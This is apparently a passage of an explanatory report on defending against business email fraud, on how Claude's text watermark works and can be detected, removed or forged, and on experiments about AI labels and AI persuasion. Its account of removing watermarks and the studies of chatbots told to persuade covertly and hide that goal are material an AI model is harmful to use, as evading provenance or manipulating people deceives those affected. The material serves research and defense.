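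Microsoft does not report how many takeovers these measures prevent. Disrupting the criminals' tools has a clearer measured effect, at least on attempts. Microsoft reports that by June 2026, phishing linked to Tycoon2FA had fallen 92% from its average in the second half of 2025, and no other service had replaced it at a similar scale. However, malicious calls through Teams rose in spring 2026 to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

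The clerk's employer can secure its own accounts but not Harlow Print's. A supplier with weak sign-in security exposes its customers to fraud, and they may bear the loss.

### Watching how an account behaves

An attacker who gets into an account may use it differently from its owner. Software can look for a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, a new sign-in method, an unusual group of recipients or a first request to change bank details. Much of this evidence concerns who is using the account, so it extends provenance beyond the domain.

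Ho and colleagues built a detector for sent email that used the number of recipients, how closely they matched groups that employees had written to before, how obscure the linked websites were, and whether the text contained phrases common in phishing. The phrases contributed little, with a weight of 0.06 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for the obscurity of the linked websites and 0.34 for the number of recipients.

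The detector was trained on emails from April to June and then scanned 87 million emails from July to October. It caught 96 of the 110 known incidents (87%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It also raised 316 false alarms, so only 23% of its alarms were correct. But that was fewer than four per organization over four months, few enough to investigate each one.

Ho and colleagues also give false-positive rates for earlier methods, which show why behavior-based detection was long impractical.

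| Detector | Main evidence | False alarms per 10,000 honest emails |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Who writes to whom | 2,000–4,000 |
| IdentityMailer | Timing, metadata and writing style | 100–1,000 |
| Earlier detector by Ho and colleagues | Sign-ins and network traffic | 0.4 |
| Detector from the 2019 study | Recipients, links and phrases | 0.04 |

The tests used different data, so the table is only a rough comparison. The 2019 detector also achieved its low rate by focusing on emails with links, usually sent to many people. It would probably miss the fraudster's reply to the clerk, which has one recipient and no link. Only 40 of the 1,902 phishing emails in the study contained a false payment request or a malicious attachment.

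Proofpoint, an email security company, argues that behavior is becoming a weaker signal of an attack. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an example from the company's October conference. One attacker wrote to more than 30 real estate agents at the same company, using a different account, property and wording each time. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. Proofpoint says filters should check what a message is meant to achieve instead of whether it looks unusual.

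Proofpoint sells software that analyzes language and intent, so it benefits if customers lose confidence in detection based on behavior alone. But it also advertises a behavior-based tool, a "Relationship Graph" that detects changes in how users communicate (Proofpoint, 2026).

In The Hacker News's example, each sender was contacting the agent for the first time, so there was no earlier behavior to compare. The example therefore does not show that behavior-based detection fails for hijacked accounts. Harlow Print's mailbox, by contrast, has years of earlier behavior. The Hacker News also cites the FBI's totals for AI-related complaints and business email compromise (BEC) as supporting evidence, but neither total measures how well any filter works.

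The claim is more convincing for behavior that appears in the text, because a language model with access to a mailbox can copy the owner's tone and refer to the right order. Attackers could already avoid some other signals, such as unusual timing, without AI. In the 2018 data, 98% of incidents began on a weekday, and the time of day matched the owner's normal pattern in 147 of the 180.

Defenders can detect a new device or a newly added sign-in method however well the attackers' messages are written. In one intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attackers signed in from a device the company did not manage and looked through several internal services within minutes. This kind of detection is imperfect. Microsoft warns that individual actions like these look ordinary and that defenders have to connect them, and the attackers also limited how quickly they downloaded files, probably to blend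 in.

Harlow Print or its email provider can check these sign-in records, but the clerk's filter has no access to them. The new bank account may be the clearest change in behavior that is visible to the clerk or the filter.

### Confirming payments through another channel

The clerk can call Harlow Print on a number already on file and ask whether it has changed banks. This works even if the domain, thread and writing style are all genuine, because a fraudster who controls the mailbox does not usually control the phone too.

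Replying to the email is not a substitute for a phone call, because the attacker may answer. Of the 154 hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues studied, 107 received at least one reply, and in 27 of those cases the attacker wrote back to reassure someone. A Teams message may be no better, since the same stolen sign-in can open both email and Teams. The clerk also has to place the call rather than accept one, because the passkey attackers phoned their victims. The number must not come from the suspicious email.

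The FBI describes a case in which a bank's check exposed a fraudulent payment. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri received a compromised email, supposedly from a title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the account and asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They proved to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

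Verifying a request sometimes takes no effort. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) recounts how someone in a meeting received an urgent, convincing payment request that appeared to come from their boss, who was sitting beside them.

Confirming every payment would take a lot of staff time, so companies can concentrate on changes to bank details. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a month, 10 of them to a new account, and each call takes 10 minutes. Calling about those 10 would take less than two hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. By Abnormal AI's figures, this rule would cover about 70% of the supplier campaigns that come from real accounts. It would also cover messages from lookalike domains and forged addresses, because the clerk does not need to know how the fraudster sent the message.

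None of these sources measures how much fraud such calls prevent. The rule also fails if staff skip it. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) includes survey cases in which fraudsters exploited "small breakdowns in verification". A company can reduce this risk by having its payment software block a new account until a second employee records the call.

Acting quickly still matters after the money has been sent. In 2025, the FBI tried to stop transfers in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion at stake. These cases include other kinds of fraud, and the figure does not measure how much victims eventually recovered.

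### Whether hijacked accounts refute provenance

Authenticated messages can still be malicious, since attackers can send them from hijacked accounts. Checking where messages come from is still useful because, by the estimate above, more than 80% of BEC attempts do not use a hijacked account. DMARC and identity checks together can address many of those.

Attackers may use hijacked accounts more as sender checks improve. Ho and colleagues suggest that lateral phishing may have spread partly because phishing from outside accounts had become too difficult. A rise in the share of attacks sent from hijacked accounts could also be a sign that sender checks are working, because the share can rise without any increase in hijacking. If hijacked accounts send 16 of every 100 business email compromise attempts and better checks eliminate 90% of the other 84, about 24 attempts remain, and hijacked accounts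 send 66% of them.

Sender checks move much of the problem to securing accounts. This is an improvement, because without the checks anyone could use Harlow Print's name. To impersonate the company convincingly, the fraudster would have to break into one of a limited number of accounts, where strong sign-in can stop many attacks. But securing an account does not establish who wrote each message, which also matters when AI agents use a person's account.

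Content inspection becomes useful again here, because software can recognize that an email asks for a change of bank details and hold the payment until someone calls the supplier. This is a narrower role than deciding whether the message is fraudulent. Asking what a message is trying to do, as Proofpoint does, cannot distinguish an honest request from a fraudulent one, because both ask the clerk to update the same record.

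Content inspection software would have to follow the whole conversation, because the first message often doesn't ask for money. In the second quarter of 2026, 87–92% of the first messages in business email compromise attempts that Microsoft detected were generic openings such as "Are you at your desk?"

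## The watermark in Claude's text

Checking the sender can show which account sent a message, but not who or what wrote it. A watermark gives evidence about what wrote the text. Anthropic began adding one to the text of new Claude models in August 2026, so some of the mail that reaches the clerk, both honest and fraudulent, probably carries it.

### How a secret key leaves a pattern

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" could come next and the software uses a random number to choose. A watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Anyone with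 the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the text fits it better than expected by chance.

Anthropic traces the approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words give each candidate word w a random-looking number u between 0 and 1. If the model gives that word probability p, the software picks the word with the largest value of

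u^(1/p).

Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The values are then about 0.32 and 0.41, so the software writes "grey". The numbers change with the preceding words, and across many such choices "overcast" would still be chosen 60% of the time. But the chosen words tend to have high numbers. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) explains that the detector checks for this by adding up −log(1 − u) for the words in the text. The sum averages 1 per word in unmarked text and more in marked text.

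*MirrorMark* (2026) points out one drawback, which is that the same prompt and key always produce the same choice. SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted, leaves some of the choice to chance. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a knockout tournament.

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed.
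2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times, and pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance decides ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new scores, until one token remains.

Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates. A faster calculation gives the same result without drawing them all.

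A single round shows where the pattern comes from. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the software draws two candidates. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws were "grey", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. After other preceding words the scores may be reversed, and its chance falls to 25%. These shifts cancel out, so the model uses each word as often as before, but the winner's score averages 0.625 across all preceding words instead of 0.5.

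More generally, the average score of the winner in one round is

0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − C),

where C is the chance that two draws give the same word. When the model has only one sensible choice, C is close to 1 and the score stays near 0.5. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", which only "Mathematica" can complete.

Readers can't tell watermarked text from unmarked text, so the clerk can't spot a marked email by reading it carefully. When Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked text differed by no more than 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested SynthID-Text on two openly available models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did.

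### Why short emails are hard to check

The detector recalculates the score of each word in a finished text and averages the scores. It needs the key but not the model. Detectors that work without a key look for typical AI phrasing instead.

Suppose each word has one score, and that marked text averages 0.6. By the formula above, a model would produce that average if it typically chose between two words with probabilities of about 72% and 28%. Unmarked text averages 0.5, but the average of any one text varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for n words. The distance between marked and unmarked text, in standard deviations, is therefore

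z = (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.5/√n) = 0.2√n.

The distance is 2 standard deviations at 100 words and 4 at 400 words, so doubling it takes four times as much text.

The detector's threshold should depend on how many false alarms its user can accept. By chance, about 2% of unmarked texts score at least 2 standard deviations above average, and about 3 in 100,000 score at least 4. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, an early paper on a related method, calculates the second figure. The next table gives approximate results for the two-word example.

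| Words in the email | Distance from unmarked text | Marked emails caught with 1% false positives | Marked emails caught with 0.003% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 standard deviation | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 37% | 2% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 70% | 12% |
| 400 | 4 | 96% | 50% |
| 900 | 6 | nearly all | 98% |

The email asking the clerk to pay Harlow Print has 12 words. If Claude wrote it, its expected score would be only 0.7 standard deviations above average. Even if all 12 words scored 1, the email would reach only 3.5 standard deviations. It would probably score lower than the formula predicts, because the model has no choice of words for the supplier's name and the amount. For the same reason, Nemecek and colleagues could detect the watermark in computer code little better than chance.

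A real detector gets more out of each word than this example, because each round of the tournament adds a score. The benefit shrinks with every round, though, because each one narrows the model's choice of words. OpenAI's figures for its own watermark are in the same range as the table. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) with a target of 1% false positives.

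Longer frauds give a detector more text to test. The invented conversation between two executives that came with the August invoices may have been long enough to carry a detectable mark, if a watermarked model wrote it. But in a genuine thread, unmarked text can dilute the mark. If a fraudster who has taken over a mailbox adds 50 marked words above 400 unmarked ones, the whole email averages only 0.51 standard deviations above normal. Even if a filter first separated the new text from the quoted text, the 50 words alone would average only 1.4.

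The simple calculation also ignores that many emails reuse the same text. A text always gets the same score under the same key, so a false alarm on a company's standard payment reminder would recur every time the company sent it. With a 1% false-positive rate, about one in 100 human-written templates would set off the detector every time it was used, so the same honest senders would be flagged repeatedly.

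### The European rules and Anthropic's rollout

Anthropic added the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required generative AI providers to mark their output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The marking has to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law exempts tools that only assist with editing and do not substantially change what the user wrote.

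A machine-readable mark is different from a label that readers can see. Article 50 requires organizations that use AI to disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* stresses that such laws do not generally require disclosure of every use of AI. An honest supplier can therefore draft a private invoice email with Claude without disclosing it.

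The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary way to comply with the article. About 190 organizations have signed it. The Next Web counts 82 signatories to the section for AI providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 152 to the section for organizations that use AI, so some signed both. The Code does not require watermarks in texts under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. This exempts the clerk's email and probably a large share of business correspondence.

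Anthropic said in August that it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to Europe, so it marks text worldwide, and users can't turn the watermark off. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that the rules gave companies until December 2 to make older models comply. In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the new Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

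Detection has lagged behind marking. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection service, but in December the service was still in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organizations, along with some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Email filters and accounts departments are not on the list. In November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that the general public could not check for the watermark either.

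This caution makes sense because anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep revising a text until it passed. But the restriction means that mail filters can't currently use the watermark, however informative it might be.

Anthropic marks files differently from text. When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches a Content Credential, a digitally signed note stating that Claude made or processed the file. The format comes from C2PA, an industry coalition whose standard camera makers and photo-editing software also use. Anyone can verify the signature without a secret key, and Anthropic offers a free tool for doing so. A Content Credential on an invoice image would be much clearer evidence than a watermark in 12 words of text, but it is also much easier to lose. OpenAI, which attaches the same kind of credential to its images, warns in *Advancing content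 provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that screenshots, resizing and changes of file format can all break it. An invoice without a credential is therefore no more suspicious than one with it, and a credential may only mean that an honest supplier used Claude to lay out the page.

### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic has not published its watermark's settings or measurements of how well its detector works. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this is the main failure of the rollout, because outsiders cannot test Anthropic's assurances or its critics' objections on the system Anthropic runs. Outsiders can test the published method on open models, but results could differ under Anthropic's settings.

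*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tested from the outside whether Claude has a watermark. The audit asked models to write a number and then choose one of four words, and checked whether the choice depended on the preceding digits, as it should if those digits help set the scores. Ten versions of the test found no such dependence in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks. A redesigned test found a large shift in that model's choices, but not in those of two Claude models without a watermark.

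Desyatirikov still classed the result as inconclusive. Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, which could have distorted the comparison. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of the same size. Later evidence favors the watermark as the explanation, however. After Anthropic started marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests. A specialist who could send the model thousands of prompts had this much trouble, so a recipient with one email and no key has little hope of detecting the watermark.

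### What OpenAI, Google and open models do

OpenAI built a text watermark years ago but did not release it. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI considered the watermark trivial to bypass and feared it could treat non-native English speakers unfairly. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI also worried that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale.

OpenAI announced a new system for watermarking and detecting text on October 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and said that access to its detector would start with researchers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that the watermark applies to text from ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the EU. Developers who use OpenAI's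 models in their own products can choose to turn it on, wherever they are.

The new system, textGrain, limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark uses up. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that this reduces repetitive output but weakens the signal.

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. In *Introducing SynthID Text*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, says that it and Google DeepMind have also released the method as a free tool. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can therefore use it too. But the watermark is part of the software that picks the words, not the model, so whoever runs the model decides whether to apply it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open-weight models is difficult.

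| Source of the text | Does it carry a watermark? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, worldwide, for the 19 listed models | Selected organizations |
| ChatGPT | Announced for eligible users in the EU | Researchers first |
| OpenAI's models in other companies' products | If the developer opts in | Researchers first |
| Gemini chatbot | Yes | No public tool, as of September 2026 |
| Open-weight models | If the person running the model applies it | Whoever has that person's key |

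A fraudster outside the EU can thus produce unmarked text just by using ChatGPT. Each company also has its own key, and Anthropic says its detector can't recognize text from another company's model. A filter would need several detectors to cover the market, and their errors would add up. Five detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked emails would together flag nearly 5% if their errors were independent.

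### What a mark would tell a mail filter

Suppose Anthropic gave an email filter access to its detector. The filter would either find a mark or find none.

A detected mark means Claude was probably involved in producing the text. Anthropic says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Translation leaves an especially strong mark, because Claude chooses every word. If Harlow Print's bookkeeper writes a reminder in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the email may carry a clearer mark than a fraudster's short note. A light correction of grammar and punctuation may leave too few of Claude's own words for a detectable mark.

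A filter that treated marks as suspicious would most hurt people who need help writing in the recipient's language. OpenAI worried about a similar unfairness in 2024. Axios raises a similar problem for public relations staff, whose own press releases could carry the mark after Claude tidies or translates them.

Anthropic also says that nothing in the watermark or its key can reveal a person, organization or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders have to trust the company on this. The published method contains no information about users, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by which key fits. No outside test could rule that out. Even if Anthropic did this, the clerk would learn which account produced the words, but she or he needs to know whether Harlow Print sent them.

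If the filter finds no mark, a person may have written the email, or a fraudster may have used a different model. The text may be too short for the filter to detect a mark, or someone may have rewritten Claude's draft. The filter will find no mark in almost all of the emails the clerk receives.

Like other detectors of machine writing, a watermark detector can flag a larger share of honest mail than of fraudulent mail. Suppose that Claude writes 5% of each, and that the detector recognizes 80% of the texts that still carry the watermark. Suppose also that half of the fraudsters who use Claude remove the watermark, while honest senders have no reason to.

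| Result | Honest emails | Fraudulent emails | Effect on the odds of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 4% | 2% | × 0.5 |
| No mark found | 96% | 98% | × 1.02 |

If one email in 1,000 is fraudulent, finding a mark in an email lowers the chance that it is fraudulent to about one in 2,000, and finding no mark leaves the chance almost unchanged. A filter that treated marked mail as safer for this reason would soon be wrong, because fraudsters would then have a reason to keep the mark. Whatever rule the filter adopts, attackers can adapt to it more easily than honest senders, who mostly don't know their mail carries a mark.

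A visible notice based on the detector would have the same weakness as evidence, whatever effect it had on readers.

### Removal and forgery

Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a complete rewrite will. Damage builds up quickly because each token's score in the tournament depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one word also disturbs the scores of the next few. If an editor changed a quarter of the words at random, only about 24% of the scores (0.75⁵) would survive. A 400-word text that had averaged 4 standard deviations above normal would fall to about 1.

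OpenAI measured a similar loss in its own system. Rijo reports that detection dropped from about 80% to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. Honest editing has the same effect, so a finance director who reworks a draft from Claude may erase the mark without meaning to.

Nemecek and colleagues find that published research contradicts two claims made in the debate after Anthropic's announcement: that the mark was useless because anyone could remove it, and that nobody could escape it. They also describe a supposed removal tool on the code-sharing site GitHub. More than 10,000 people bookmarked it within a week, although its makers had published no evidence that it worked. The bookmarks show that interest in removing the mark is high, but not how many people succeed.

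Forgery is the opposite problem, in which someone makes human writing appear to carry a model's mark. United Nations University cites work presented in 2024 in which researchers at ETH Zurich cheaply forged and removed several earlier watermarks, with a high success rate. Given this result, a school or court should not treat a detected mark as proof that someone used Claude. The result does not show that Claude's watermark is equally vulnerable, since its settings are secret and the researchers did not test it.

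For payment fraud, forging the watermark is a smaller concern than removing it, because a fraudster gains little by making a message look machine-written. Forgery would matter more if filters blocked marked mail, because an attacker might then get a competitor's honest messages blocked by adding the mark to text the competitor reuses. An unmarked open model raises neither problem and is probably the simplest choice for a fraudster who worries about detection.

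### Where the watermark is useful

The watermark is much more useful for studying large collections of text than for checking single emails. Hao and colleagues' estimate for Barracuda's mail depended on their detectors' false-positive rates staying constant even as people's writing changed. A watermark detector largely avoids this problem because its scores depend on a secret key, not on whether the prose sounds like AI. With access to the detector, researchers could estimate more reliably how much spam comes from Claude, although they would miss heavily edited text and text from other companies' models.

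An investigator can also learn more from short messages by combining them. Suppose Claude wrote 1,000 posts opposing a new housing development, each 40 words long and posted from a different account. In the example above, one post would be only 1.3 standard deviations above normal, which is far too weak to show anything, but all 40,000 words together would be 40 standard deviations above. Even if Claude wrote only a tenth of the posts, the collection would average 0.51 and be 4 standard deviations above normal.

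An investigator would still have to compare this share with the share among ordinary posts, since real residents use Claude too. Finding the watermark in a tenth of the posts might be normal, but finding it in nearly all of them would be hard to explain if the accounts belonged to unrelated people. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) names detecting disinformation campaigns as one of the benefits of provenance.

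Pooling also requires the posts to differ from one another. Repeated text gets the same scores each time, so a million copies of one invoice template give the detector hardly more evidence than a single copy. Pooling therefore works best against campaigns that use a model to write each message afresh. Filters that look for repeated text are most likely to miss these same campaigns.

A watermark could also help after a fraud. If the police found one in a series of fraudulent emails, they would know which AI company to ask for records. Those records, rather than the watermark itself, might lead to the account that produced the text. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of after-the-fact investigation easier than building safety into the model. It would come too late to stop the clerk's payment, but it could help close accounts that a fraudster was still using.

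Other uses of the watermark have little to do with fraud. A publisher can check whether text it commissioned involved Claude before deciding what to disclose, and a company can confirm that its own AI output carries the marks the law requires. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark whose traces pass into models trained on marked text. A developer could use such traces as evidence that someone had trained a competing model on the developer's output without permission.

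## Whether an AI label weakens a persuasive message

Readers can't see a watermark, so it can influence them only if someone turns it into a visible label. Unlike the fraud in the clerk's email, political persuasion often involves no lie about who is speaking. If a campaign sends a voter arguments for denser housing under its own name, the arguments are no weaker because a language model wrote them. The label might still make the voter more skeptical, and several research teams have tested whether it does.

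### Labels on written messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. GPT-4o wrote a message of about 100 words on each of four little-discussed policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. Each participant rated their agreement with one policy proposal from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and then rated their agreement again.

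Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text. Only the stated author varied.

| What participants learned about the author | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| An "expert AI model" | 9.4 points |
| A human policy expert | 10.7 points |
| Nothing | 9.4 points |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. A label could still remove almost a fifth of a message's effect, but a much larger reduction is unlikely.

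Disbelief in the labels does not explain the result. In the AI-label group, 94.6% passed a check of whether they believed the label, as did 89.3% of the human-label group. The check was lenient, because people who doubted the label when asked still passed if they had not questioned it earlier. Still, the labels clearly affected who readers thought had written the message, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought it was a model.

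The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI. The journal version, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), cautions that a more generic or skeptical label might work differently. The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm views, to give the messages a good chance of persuading.

### Telling people what a chatbot is for

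A later experiment used a plainer label and a chatbot that could reply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each talk briefly with the chatbot about one of 60 policies. They introduced the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Its instructions, which most participants did not see, were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

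| What participants saw | Average shift toward the campaign's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98–99% said afterward that they had been talking to one. Nearly a third of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

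Disclosing the chatbot's instructions cut the effect roughly in half. The disclosure covered the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all three together, so they can't say which mattered most.

All three groups knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the second group knew what tool was being used and roughly who was using it. Their views still moved by 13 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the chatbot's prompt from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). That study of 19 models traced much of their persuasive power to prompting and to later stages of training, neither of which an "AI-generated" label reveals.

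A campaign's purpose is harder to verify than its name. A digital signature can prove that the campaign issued a disclosure of its purpose, but not that the disclosure is honest or complete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this weakness and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

A general warning does not depend on the campaign's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation with a chatbot that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate and that a model may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

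The general warning contains no evidence about where a particular message came from, so it is not provenance. A platform could show it beside every chatbot, but people might stop noticing it, and it could make them discount accurate arguments. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Where labels have changed beliefs

AI labels have had clearer effects on posts with images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, labeling the image as AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and labeling it as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. The AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

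A photograph persuades by appearing to record an event, and an AI label undermines that appearance. An argument about college athletes' pay doesn't depend on its author in the same way. This would explain why labels affected the images and not the policy messages, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

The same explanation fits news reports, which readers usually cannot check themselves. An AI label can make readers believe these reports less without helping them tell true ones from false ones. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which a label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, because readers assumed that AI had fabricated the whole story.

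Other results suggest that an AI label may weaken a message. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. People can still be influenced by an argument they judge unpersuasive, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes before and after the message. But a medical review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, cites a study of 554 people in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

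A label can also help the persuader. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political view when they believed it came from AI, so a campaign trying to win over opponents might want to display the label.

### Why AI persuades better than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated a British policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers subtracted the change in ratings after a neutral chat from the change after a persuasive one.

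| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who had time to research the topics and could win cash prizes. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

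The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. With them, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more.

In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

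Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI or a human, so the experiments can't show what a label would do. They do suggest that a label might do little, because it leaves all 37 claims in the conversation and most readers will not check them.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

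### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot under conditions closer to everyday use. They had 3,160 American voters use a general-purpose chatbot for several weeks, then randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

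The covert chatbot moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

It would be easy to conclude that persuasion works better when it is open. But the two conditions differed in much more than openness.

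| | Covert persuasion | Open persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40% of users never encountered the topic | The conversation was about the topic |
| Typical amount of text on the topic | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Style | A passing mention, at most once per session | Sustained argument |
| When researchers measured opinion | At the end of eight weeks | Right after the conversation |
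| Did people know they were using AI? | Yes | Yes |

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The average effect on the three-question scale was 0.034 standard deviations, so the effect on those who encountered an argument was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07. That is about a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. The remaining gap could come from differences in the length, focus or timing of the conversations.

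To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers must keep the chatbot the same and vary only what people learn about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this and found that disclosing the chatbot's instructions made it less persuasive. Treating the 20-point gap between Velez's two conditions as the effect of disclosure would lead to the opposite conclusion.

Provenance would not have exposed the covert chatbot either. A watermark would have identified the model and a sender credential would have identified the operator, but neither would have revealed the secret instructions. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for such instructions by inspecting the content of many answers at once, checking whether a chatbot's responses to the same prompts become more political.

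Even without an audit, the covert group was slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### The Reddit experiment

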